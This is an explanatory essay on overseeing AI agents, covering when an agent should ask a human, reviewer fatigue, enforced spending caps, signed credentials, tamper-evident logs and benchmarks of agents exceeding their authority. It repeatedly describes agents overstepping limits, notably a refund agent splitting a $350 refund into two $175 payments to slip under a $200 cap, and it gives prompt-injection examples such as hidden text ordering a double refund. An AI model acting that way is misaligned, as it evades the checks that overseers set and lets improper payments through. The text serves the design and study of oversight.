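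If the reviewer also rejects a fraction r of good actions, each worth B, the benefit of asking must exceed that loss too, and the condition becomes qdL > c + (1 - q)rB. For example, if an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and -20 with probability 0.01, acting without asking has an expected value of 9.7. A reviewer who catches every harmful case but rejects a tenth of the good ones lowers the expected value to 8.91, even when c = 0.

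An agent can also apply the formula to the wrong unit. If 5% of claims are false and a human catches 70% of those, asking about a $350 claim saves $12.25 on average and costs $7, so the agent should ask. If the agent instead runs the calculation on each of two $175 payments, asking saves only about $6.13 per payment, which is less than the $7 cost, so it makes both payments without asking. A better threshold would not have prevented the tent refund unless the designer had also told the agent to apply it to the whole claim.

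### When the agent knows something the reviewer doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that always asking can be a mistake, even if the human is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

In their example, an agent has code for deleting files, and it knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system. Only the human knows which system she has. All four combinations are equally likely:

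| | Old-system code | New-system code |
|---|---|---|
| Human has the old system | +3 | -5 |
| Human has the new system | -1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse if she has the old system, where running the code loses 1 on average, and to approve if she has the new one, where it gains 2. Their average payoff is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the agent asks only about code for the new system, which can crash her computer, and runs code for the old system without asking, since the worst that code can do is fail harmlessly.

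Garber and colleagues also prove that always deferring is optimal again if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed. If the agent can send only a limited message, its best strategy in some of their games is to defer less often than it would with no message.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works through a case in which the question itself carries information. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the floor operator can't see. To her, the grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and -840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 - 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would say yes if the robot asked. The robot can predict this, and asking carries a penalty, so it grabs the item without asking and the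 stack falls.

If she and the robot both understand a question to mean "I have found a hazard", she stops the grab. The robot doesn't know how much she values safety compared with speed, but if each question carries a penalty of 100, it should ask when the chance that she would count the accident as a loss of 840 exceeds 100/840, or about 0.12. This applies the qdL rule to uncertainty about her preferences. The refund agent's clerk is in a similar position if she sees only an amount and a green button. When the agent asks about a $350 tent, it should tell her what it noticed. If it sends the same question about every parcel with an odd address, she will reasonably stop treating the question as a warning.

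*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a choice that recurs at every step. The agent decides whether to act or ask, while the human decides whether to trust it or check, and she can't override an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on both sides' payoffs, an agent that gains by acting more independently cannot make the human worse off. They treat those conditions as requirements for designers to meet when setting the costs and penalties. In one simulation, the overseer knew nothing about the task and picked a random move that avoided immediate danger. The pair still learned to avoid every safety violation, so an overseer may be useful without knowing a better way to do the task.

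### Each question uses up attention

So far d has been a fixed number, but if the clerk tires, each question lowers d for later ones. Suppose she starts the day catching 90% of false claims and loses one percentage point with every question. Early in the morning, the agent has a $100 claim with a 10% chance of being false. Asking about it saves 0.1 × 0.9 × $100 = $9 and costs $7. But thirty $350 claims, equally doubtful, will reach her later that day, and the lost percentage point costs 0.01 × 0.1 × $350 = 35 cents on each, or $10.50 in all. The agent should therefore ask only if asking saves more than $7 + $10.50 = $17.50, so it should not ask about this claim.

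*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates reviewer fatigue on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, after which her reliability falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. When she reviewed 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when she reviewed them all. Turan notes that this pattern follows from the assumption about fatigue and that only a study of real reviewers could confirm it. The high failure rates also reflect a weak automatic filter and the difficulty of the cases.

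Reviewers may also give less effort to each item because other items are waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who decides how long to spend on each AI-written draft. Spending more time reduces the risk of error but lengthens the queue. As her time becomes scarcer, she checks each draft less and lets more through unchecked, so the share of errors she catches depends on her workload as well as her skill. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to "span of control", the management term for how many workers one manager can supervise, and add that the right number varies with the task.

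*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that may share one human. Each agent can search old records for a missing detail, ask the human, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. The model has separate costs for interrupting the human, the time they spend answering, and delay to the task. An agent with no other work should search until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask. In one example, it should ask at once if the interruption cost is 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six if it is 60. An agent with other work can do better by asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer.

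Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from one task alone can always determine which question a human should answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent can probably find the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, but its agent probably can't. If only these two are waiting, the human should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the human can resolve, B should come first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the human free for the third task. Their practical method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. It came within 0.07% of the optimum on average and beat three common rules by 18% to 31% in synthetic tests. However, it assumes that every human answer is correct, so it doesn't account for errors by a tired reviewer.

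### When nobody replies

The off-switch game also assumes that the human replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) identifies the same assumption in Eric Horvitz's LookOut, a calendar assistant from 1999 that could act, do nothing or start a dialog with its user. The paper also describes how this assumption became a problem in *Electric Elves*, a University of Southern California project with more users. Each researcher had a software agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations.

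The first Friday agents learned from their users' past answers when to decide alone and when to ask. After asking, a Friday would wait indefinitely for a reply while the other participants waited in the meeting room. The team then had each Friday decide for itself if its user didn't reply within five minutes. Under this system, one Friday canceled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples, and it also volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A Friday also delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

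The 50 delays resemble the split refund because each followed a rule Friday had learned that didn't account for the number of earlier delays. The canceled research meeting shows a different weakness. Friday had asked because it wasn't well placed to decide, and it was no better placed after five minutes without a reply.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of who decides, for how long, and what happens next. They write H(5)A for giving the human five minutes and then letting the agent decide. A step marked D changes the arrangements to buy time, for example by postponing the meeting, so HDHA means ask, postpone, ask again, then decide. To compare strategies, they calculate

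expected value = ∫ P(t) [Q(t) - W(t)] dt,

where P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision and W(t) is the cost of having waited until then. Postponing adds its own cost and makes later waiting cheaper.

On this account, an agent should take a decision back if the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's judgment over its own. But if the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays the same from minute to minute, an agent that was right to wait at the start should keep waiting. Postponing helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely, since otherwise the extra time makes little difference.

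For a small meeting whose user was in the office, the model assigned a value of 14.8 to deciding alone, -277 to asking and waiting forever, and 41.9 to asking and then deciding. Postponing before the final decision raised the last value only to 42.05. When the user was away from the department, postponing reduced the value from 31.4 to 28.0. No strategy was best in every situation, so the team had each Friday agent recalculate as circumstances changed.

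About ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated any of the four failures. Its remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. Some users started arriving early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. *Electric Elves*, a 2008 retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, lists privacy and office social norms among the project's lessons.

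The refund agent's instructions don't say what to do if it asks the clerk about a $350 claim on Friday evening and has no answer by Monday. If it paid automatically after a time limit, claims could be paid without the manager's review. It would be better for the agent to ask the clerk, tell the customer when to expect an answer, try the manager if the clerk doesn't reply, and withhold payment until someone decides. The professor whose agent needed her during a twelve-hour flight could have named a colleague for it to ask when she couldn't be reached.

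### What expected value leaves out

In the off-switch game, the human and the robot share one payoff, which doesn't depend on who made the decision. If a clerk who reviews an agent's claim payments catches no errors, asking her is worth as much as acting without her, minus the loss from interrupting her. The formula treats a false claim that the agent paid by itself the same as one the clerk approved, although the clerk is now answerable for the one she approved. It also leaves out the incentive this gives a designer who expects approval to shift blame to the clerk. That designer has a reason to make the agent ask even if she catches nothing, which might create a moral crumple zone.

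*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that records each approval under a named person, so an investigator can trace one given reflexively. The agent's mandate also sets how often it may escalate, and too many requests lead to a narrower scope or a second approver. The system does not assess how well the person evaluates each request. If the shop adopted only the named record, the clerk would be responsible for approvals she gave carelessly because of her workload.

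Expected value also can't express a limit that holds regardless of the odds. Suppose the agent estimates that a $350 claim has a 1% chance of being false. With a 70% catch rate, asking saves $2.45 on average and costs $7, so under the formula the agent should pay the claim without asking. But the manager said that a person must look at claims of this size, whatever the agent estimates. She may have reasons that the calculation omits, or she may want to keep the decision. A fixed limit also protects her if the agent underestimates the chance of fraud, which would make it ask too rarely under the formula.

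Several designs add such limits on top of the calculation. *A2H* (2026), a protocol for agents that contact humans, requires approval for actions marked as irreversible, such as transferring funds, however confident the agent is. In Electric Elves, the designers gave a fourth postponement of the same meeting an infinite penalty, which ruled it out. Users could also forbid particular actions or situations. Some banned moving meetings to lunchtime, and their Friday agents then had to find the best plan that avoided this, even if a lunchtime meeting scored higher.

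The shop's cap forbids an action, a payment above $200. If it had instead forbidden a situation, "more than $200 refunded on one order without review", the agent could have made the first $175 payment but not the second. A voucher would also have counted if the shop had included vouchers in the total. The drawback of such a limit is that the clerk also has to review large claims that are almost certainly honest, which leaves her less attention for the doubtful ones.

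## Where limits are enforced and how authorization is recorded

A limit on the total refunded per order would have held back the second tent payment, but the shop still has to decide where to enforce it. The manager can write the limit into the agent's instructions, or trust that the provider has trained the model to follow limits. She can also have the designer build it into the harness, which blocks the payment whatever the model outputs.

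### Instructions and training

A written instruction is very easy to add, and it can include the manager's reason as well as her number. But it can be lost during a long run, because when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, collect several measurements of this loss. In one of them, from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. Copying the constraints out in a separate pass and pinning them preserved most of them. A cap in the system prompt is probably safer than one the clerk types in the middle of a run, because harnesses usually summarize the conversation but leave the system prompt unchanged.

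Yan's *When 'Do Not' Is Not Deny* (2026) examined instruction files and found that 84–96% of their security rules had no matching control in the harness. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents obey such rules, but an agent that obeys a rule against making payments 99 times in 100 would still make one prohibited payment.

Limits set in training apply in every shop that uses the model, including those that write poor instructions. Some providers publish the behavior they aim for. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", which gives each instruction an authority level so that the model can resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. In the same document, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling their side effects. The October 2025 edition of the spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists "staying within bounds" among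 the ways to reduce the damage from a model's mistakes.

This ranking helps when a customer demands $350 at once, since the shop's instructions outrank hers. It helps less in the tent case, because "settle valid claims" and "pay at most $200 per action" both come from the shop, so ranking by source gives them equal priority.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on September 14, 2026, addresses that conflict. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published in THE Journal that month, reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models similarly puts human oversight ahead of helpfulness, and a model that can't finish a job within its limits should report this instead of getting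 around a safeguard.

A shop can't rely on the Microsoft draft yet. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that it covers only the company's in-house models, and *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a guide for development in 2027 and beyond. Even a model trained on the draft would have to recognize two payments of $175 as a workaround. If it read "per action" literally, it would treat both payments as allowed and have no reason to fail the task. No provider has seen the reason for this shop's cap, so none can train a model on it.

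### One refund through an enforced design

The designer could instead assume that the model will sometimes get it wrong, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *AgenticOS*, a proposal for an operating system built for agents. They assume that an attacker may have full control of the agent, and they don't rely on a language model to spot every malicious instruction. Before it starts, the agent must submit a manifest declaring what its task requires, and the system creates only those abilities. If the manifest doesn't mention sending files, the agent has no function for sending them.

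At the shop, the manager would sign a credential for the refund agent on Monday morning. It would cover refunds on the shop's own orders, allow up to $200 per order, name the clerk as the contact for larger refunds, and expire at 6 p.m. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials of this kind, which tie an agent to a human for a limited time. In the paper's account, an agent exceeds its authority if it uses a permission it never received, spends beyond its budget or continues after the credential expires. The signature also prevents the manager from later denying that they issued the credential.

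In the design by Zhao and colleagues, a gateway keeps the real credentials, such as the shop's payment key, and the agent gets only a token tied to its identity, its manifest, the chain of requests and a budget. A thief who copied the token would struggle to use it for any other task.

When the agent requests a $175 refund on the tent order, the harness checks the signature, the expiry time, the order and the amount. The designer has to add the amount check herself. Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), another work that Shah and Kathrotia cite, audited three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could see, but none checked the values in each call by default. An agent with access to a refund tool could therefore refund any amount the payment service accepted.

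The check on the amount can cap each payment or the total refunded on an order. A per-payment cap allows a new payment x if x ≤ 200. A cumulative cap requires looking up T, the total already refunded on the order, and allows the payment only if T + x ≤ 200.

| Request on the tent order | Cap of $200 per payment | Cap of $200 per order |
|---|---|---|
| First payment, $175 | $175, so pay | $0 + $175 = $175, so pay |
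| Second payment, $175 | $175, so pay | $175 + $175 = $350, so hold and ask the clerk |

Zhao and colleagues call the general problem a capability-composition attack, in which each request passes its own check but the combination causes harm. Here the harm arises in the same way, though no attacker is involved.

The cumulative cap can also fail if the agent sends both requests at the same instant, because each check may read a total of $0 and let its payment through. The harness should add the amount to the total before it releases the money, and subtract it if the payment fails. The result in the table is also odd, because the customer has half her refund while the clerk is still deciding whether she should get any. A harness that looked up the value of the claim in the order system could have held the first payment as well.

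A request held by the harness goes to the clerk with the total, the earlier payment and the photographs. If she approves it and the agent pays, but the system crashes before the agent records the payment, the agent may pay again on the same approval after the restart. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes how this happens even when each token works only once, because the system issues a new token for each retry. Shah and Kathrotia summarize the remedy as counting how often the agent has used each approval and keeping that count outside the conversation.

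The last step is the log entry, for which *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) specifies eight fields per action. In the tent example, five of them would record the refund the model proposed; the rule that held it, with that rule's version; the clerk's approval, with the prompt she saw; the command that ran; and the effect on the customer's account. The other three would record the documents the agent had read, the software version, and the grant the agent acted under.

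The recorder protects the entries with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data changes the hash. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so anyone who edits one entry must also rewrite every entry after it. Someone who controls the whole log could do that, so Bindschaedler and colleagues regularly post a hash of the log to a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. They think a company auditing itself can instead use storage that nobody can overwrite. The blockchain is for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

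In tests on synthetic workloads, the recorder caught every edit, deletion, reordering and forked copy. But it can't guarantee that every action reaches the log, and once an attacker controls the machine, new entries may be false when they are written.

These checks add so little delay that speed is a poor reason to leave them out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on Aegis, a firewall that inspects each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. Checking and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how Aegis would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

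### When the agent hands work to a second agent

If the refund agent needs a second agent to inspect the photographs of the torn floor, the harness issues the second agent its own credential. That credential may not include any permission the refund agent lacks or outlast the refund agent's own credential. Here, it could give access to the photographs on one order for ten minutes, with no power to pay. Software can compare the two agents' permissions without calling a model, and Shah and Kathrotia include this comparison among the checks a harness should make at every handover.

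If the customer has hidden an instruction such as "approve this claim and refund it twice" in a picture, the photo agent can't carry it out because it has no access to payments, but it can still send back a false report. The refund agent should therefore receive the report with a label showing that it is based on material from the customer. Shah and Kathrotia want such labels to follow the content through every summary and handover.

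Budgets need a different rule from permissions. If the refund agent may spend $200 on an order and gives each of two helpers a $200 budget, neither helper's budget exceeds the parent's, but together they can spend $400. The helpers' budgets plus whatever the parent has already spent must total no more than the parent's limit. Alternatively, all three agents can draw on one running total, which is simpler and gives the clerk one number to check.

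Narrowing an agent's permissions does not correct a mistaken request. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank can stop a junior pilot from speaking up. They fear that agents trained to follow instructions and to please will be just as slow to challenge a mistaken request. They propose designing agents to stop and query requests that break no rule but are ambiguous in context. For example, the photo agent might receive the request "confirm the tear" before anyone has established that there is one.

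They also want stricter controls on tasks that can't be undone, such as making a trade or sending an email, than on drafting. For the shop, this suggests that the refund agent should be free to grant inspections but never payments. A second inspection can correct a bad one, but money sent to a dishonest customer is hard to get back.

Months after a payment, someone may need to work out which grant authorized it. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary logs often can't show this. For example, an agent might work under two grants, the manager's for refunds and the owner's for a recall of faulty stoves. Within one hour it reads orders and messages, writes to customers and pays out $60. Each line in the log gives only the tool, the agent and the result, so no one can tell from the log whether the $60 was a refund or part of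 the recall.

The paper's example has six actions in a file store, a wiki and a chat tool, taken under two grants. An investigator could group the actions by tool or by trace (a set of steps that triggered one another), but could not confirm from the log that either grouping matches the grants. The paper also gives a short general proof that if no log entry carries information about the grant, at least two assignments of actions to grants fit the same log, and later analysis cannot determine which is correct.

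Mishra and Sharad attach the grant to every action as it happens and record which grants came from which, so the manager can ask for everything done under her Monday credential, including what the photo agent did. A session number wouldn't be enough, because a retry may open a new session under the same grant, a helper agent has its own sessions, and a flat number can't show that one grant came from another. If the second agent belongs to another company, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that its log include the fingerprint of the entry in which the first agent made the request, along with a signed statement of the scope.

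### What an auditor needs from the record

Nian and colleagues divide the requirements into five dimensions of auditability. They argue that an audit needs all five, because each can fail while the other four hold.

| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | In the tent case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Both payments, with amounts and order number |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including refusals, retries and approvals | Whether the harness had already refused $350 |
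| Policy checkability | Whether the record is enough to decide if the agent kept a rule | The total per order |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain of people and components behind the action | The manager's grant, the agent, the harness and the payment service |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | Signed entries, each linked to the one before |

The second dimension greatly affects how the two tent refunds look. If the log contains only successful payments, they look like a clumsy but innocent choice. If it also contains a refused request for $350 a few seconds earlier, they look like a way around the refusal. Nian and colleagues describe the same ambiguity with an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first attempt. They call this dimension one of the most neglected in current tools.

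Checking a log against a rule can show that the rule was kept, that it was broken, or that the case is undecidable. The case is provably undecidable whenever the log omits a field the rule depends on. To check "no more than $200 per order without approval", for example, an auditor needs the order number and the approval. If the log has no order numbers, the auditor can't settle any case, no matter how many payments it records. The designer should therefore write the rules first and use them to decide which fields to log.

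Nian and colleagues also ran an automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects to gauge how far existing software falls short. The scan produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it. They present these results as a lower bound on the shortfall, reasoning that a system that doesn't validate tool inputs is unlikely to keep trustworthy records of them. That is plausible, but the scan counted security weaknesses, not gaps in logs, and only 134 findings fell in its highest confidence tier. Several of the projects are also research code that was never intended to control a payment system.

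Agent logs also omit basic information. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing records of agent runs through an automatic rule checker, the records rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. According to Shah and Kathrotia, who describe the study, the checker could therefore do little more than flag risky types of action. It caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. The runs came from research benchmarks, where nobody was approving real transactions, so commercial logs may be better. Still, people develop monitoring tools on records like these.

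Some causes of an agent's decisions never appear in a log of messages and tool calls. If an agent abandons a line of work and the harness deletes it from the conversation, the server running the model may keep its internal state from the deleted part. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), this leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the deleted text was no longer in the request. The fault arises only when the server keeps that state after the deletion, and rebuilding the state from scratch fixed every case.

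Sometimes the log is missing, or an agent's output has passed through so many emails and tickets that nothing shows where it came from. Nian and colleagues report a method that adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words, which an auditor with the key can detect afterwards. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, one measure of attribution fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method works only if someone added the pattern beforehand, and it can't repair a falsified record or show whether an agent followed a rule. It also wouldn't help much with the tent, since a payment contains almost no text.

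### Finding the step that went wrong

Even with a good log, an investigator has to find the step that caused the failure, which in a long run may mean searching through thousands of steps. Several groups have tried to automate the search. The 2025 Who&When benchmark collects logs of failed runs by teams of agents. The best of the first three methods tested on it identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

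Later methods do better. DeFA, from October 2026, traces a failure backward through a graph of dependencies between steps. Of the methods its developers compared on Who&When, it was the most accurate at identifying both the agent and the step responsible for the failure. It still has to infer the dependencies from logs that don't record them.

Shah and Kathrotia's harness writes a log entry whenever information moves from one place to another, for instance into the agent's memory, into a summary or to a second agent. They ran 120 harmless tasks and 120 with a planted fault, then searched backward from each failure. The search found the exact step in 10.8% of the faulty runs with a standard tracing format, 16.7% with a log of tool calls alone, and 98.3% (118 of 120) with the harness's full records. Removing the links that show which piece of information came from which cut that last figure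 to 48.3%.

That result isn't comparable with the 14.2%, because the same two people designed the records and chose the six kinds of fault, so the log was bound to contain the right clues. The failures in Who&When arose on their own. The comparison within their experiment is still informative, since only the records changed. The logs, rather than the methods, may explain part of the poor early performance on Who&When.

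There may also be no single step where things went wrong. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026) examined software repairs that passed their tests but left a security hole. The mistake rarely began at the edit, and the judges agreed more often on the kind of mistake than on exactly when it occurred. The tent case is similar. One investigator would point to the second payment, another to the moment the model settled on two payments, and a third to the words "per action", which the manager wrote weeks before the run began.

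### Why a complete log doesn't name who should answer

Even if the shop's log scored perfectly on all five dimensions, with a complete record that nobody had tampered with, an auditor would find no violation in it. The rule in force that day capped each payment at $200, and both of the agent's payments complied. But they went against the manager's reason for the cap, which the log would contain only if someone had written it down.

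Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which seems right. They also describe accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. The word "responsibility" needs some care here, because their chain of responsibility runs from the user through the agent to skills, tools and services. Most of these are software, which Porter and colleagues think has no duties it could fail to meet. Shah and Kathrotia are more cautious and treat tracing a technical failure as separate from allocating legal or organizational responsibility.

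Something can also influence an action without justifying it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, builds its framework around this distinction. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action but cannot justify it. Suppose the log shows that the refund agent read the policy on damaged goods just before it paid. The policy justified a $350 refund, but not paying it in two parts.

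Knowing the grant doesn't settle who is to blame either. If a customer's message contains a hidden command and the agent obeys it, the payment is still attributed to the manager's grant, and an owner who read only the grant number would wrongly blame the manager. Mishra and Sharad accept this openly, since their system attributes actions to grants and doesn't try to infer whether a deviation came from intent, error or manipulation.

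In *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Tibebu and Shemtaga model teams of people and agents mathematically. In their model, once a team's combined autonomy passes a threshold and its members' actions feed back into one another, no rule for assigning responsibility can satisfy four basic requirements at once. Audits restore the ability to meet all four only if someone also restricts the team's autonomy. How much this matters in practice depends on whether anyone can measure autonomy in a real workplace well enough to locate the threshold. A single agent that has a $200 limit and can ask a clerk seems very different from the teams they model.

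If a log records only that a clerk approved a refund, she appears responsible for letting it through. Bindschaedler and colleagues also record the prompt the approver saw, which can protect her. If the prompt showed only an amount and a green button, the designer of the screen should have to explain why it gave her so little information.

### Privacy and the time it takes to read

A complete log would contain every message, photograph and address that passed through the agent. But a customer who photographs a torn tent in her living room hasn't agreed to let the shop's auditors examine the room. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a designer builds the record rather than as a sixth dimension. This is simple, but it leaves each designer to decide how to balance privacy against a complete record.

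Encryption solves part of this problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the content separately from the chain of fingerprints and encrypt each entry under its own key. An auditor investigating three refunds out of a thousand gets three keys and can't derive the others from them. But if a court orders the shop to hand over the key for a whole batch, every entry in that batch becomes readable.

The same separation should let the shop delete a photograph without breaking the chain, because the chain needs only the photograph's fingerprint. An auditor could then confirm that the photograph existed but couldn't see whether it showed a tear. Deletion is harder when agents have memories. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep any conversation that contributed to an agent's memory for as long as that memory lasts, so that people can trace where it came from. Deleting a customer's data at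 her request may therefore erase the explanation for a later decision, and the shop may be legally required to keep some of its logs anyway.

The disagreement over the model's reasoning is sharper. Baum and colleagues want the principal to see enough of it to judge each action against her purposes. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because reasoning traces vary between model versions, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may fall under contracts that forbid logging them. Without the reasoning, the manager can see that the agent split the payment but not whether it did so to avoid asking the clerk. A trace might not settle that either, since it can differ from what went on inside the model. A short stated reason attached to each payment still seems worth having, as long as nobody treats it as proof of why the agent acted.

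The log needs comparatively little storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate about 512 bytes per entry, so a thousand entries take up half a megabyte, although screenshots can raise this to hundreds of megabytes or more. The clerk's time is more limited. Suppose the agent handles 300 refunds a day and logs eight steps for each. At five seconds per entry, reading all 2,400 would take her three hours and twenty minutes, and she would probably still miss the paired payments because each one looks normal.

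Structured fields let a reviewer search the logs instead of reading through them. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder on their own synthetic workloads, looking up which safeguards had acted and who had delegated what. It returned only relevant entries. With plain text search over unstructured logs, about 1% of the results were relevant for the first question and 8% for the second.

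Someone still has to think of what to search for. A standing search for orders with several refunds totalling more than $200 would have found the tent order on the first day.

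## Experiments on whether agents stay within their authority

The shop can find a split payment by searching the log, but only after the money has gone. Before relying on a $200 cap, it would want to know how often an agent exceeds its authority when the software doesn't stop it. Several teams measured this in 2026 by giving agents ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces where they were able to take a forbidden action.

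### How AuthorizationBench works

AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, is the broadest of these tests. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent did something its principal hadn't authorized, drawing on social media, forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a runnable task, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to produce 242 more, for a total of 286. The tasks cover ten areas, including travel, healthcare, finance and software.

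Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts:

- the instruction (I), which is the principal's request in ordinary language;
- the completion criteria (C), any one of which counts as finishing the job;
- the out-of-authorization actions (O), listed one by one for that task.

In one task, the principal asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile, and authorizes it to consult a forum but not to post there. The agent uses the principal's account to post a forum reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. The run counts as complete because the fix satisfies C, and as out of authorization because the forum reply matches O.

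To write such a contract for refunds, the shop would have to say in advance what belongs in O, including whether split payments do.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judges each run from the full record and the final state of the files. The out-of-authorization rate is

rate = (1/N) Σᵢ Vᵢ,

where N is the number of runs and Vᵢ is 1 if the judge finds at least one action from O in run i, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes five forbidden actions in one run counts once. An action that nobody listed in O doesn't count at all, so the rate probably misses some oversteps.

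A human labeled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on completion in all 100 and on authorization in 97. In one of the three disagreements, a performer had asked the AI agent to send her show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venues, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought this went beyond "dates". The judge accepted it because O listed only sending the full export of her records.

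The sandbox has no access controls that would block the actions in O. The agent can finish every task without taking any of them, which Zhang and colleagues checked by running both paths. The run continues after the agent meets a completion criterion so that the judge can see what it does next. Nothing the agent reads is supposed to reveal the boundary, so the agent has to infer it from the instruction and the situation. If the agent asks a question, a second language model answers as the principal.

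### Where the pressure comes from

Zhang and colleagues sort the pressures on an agent into 14 "situational triggers". Five come from the principal's instructions or settings, and nine from elsewhere in the environment. The examples in the table are invented for the camping shop.

| Source | Trigger | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Vague scope | "Clear the refund backlog" doesn't say whether to include disputed claims |
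| Instructions | Ambiguous phrase | "Per action" could mean per payment or per claim |
| Instructions | Expired instruction | A holiday waiver of return deadlines is still in the agent's memory in March |
| Instructions | Unranked goals | "Answer within the hour" and "check every photograph" can't both be met |
| Instructions | Conflicting authorizations | A standing setting bans refunds on sale items, but today's message asks for one |
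| Environment | Leftovers from another session | The agent applies an exception it made for a different customer |
| Environment | Too much material | An exclusion at the start of a very long file gets lost |
| Environment | Tempting neighbor | An urgent complaint about another shop's tent sits beside the claim |
| Environment | Inconvenient proper route | Asking the clerk takes several steps and a second payment takes one |
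| Environment | Changed system | The payment tool now pays at once, though its manual describes a review queue |
| Environment | Changed social situation | A customer copies in her hiking club, and a reply to all would include her address |
| Environment | Persuasion without authority | A customer insists that the clerk always approves claims like hers |
| Environment | Malicious command | Hidden text in an attachment orders a double refund |
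| Environment | Forged authority | A fake policy document raises the cap to $500 |

Only the last two are malicious. The tent refund fits at least two of the others, because the cap was ambiguous and the proper route was slower than the shortcut.

### How often agents overstepped

Zhang and colleagues ran the 286 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They tested each model at low and high reasoning effort, a setting for how much it thinks before acting, and in three harnesses: OpenHands, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the Claude Agent SDK. Agents overstepped their authority in 1,315 of the 6,864 runs across these 24 configurations, or 19.2%.

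The lowest rate was 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and the highest was 26.6% (GLM 5.3), both at high effort in the OpenAI harness. Averages differed more between models (15.4% to 23.7%) than between harnesses (18.1% to 19.7%), although GPT-5.6 Sol did noticeably worse in the Claude harness than in the other two.

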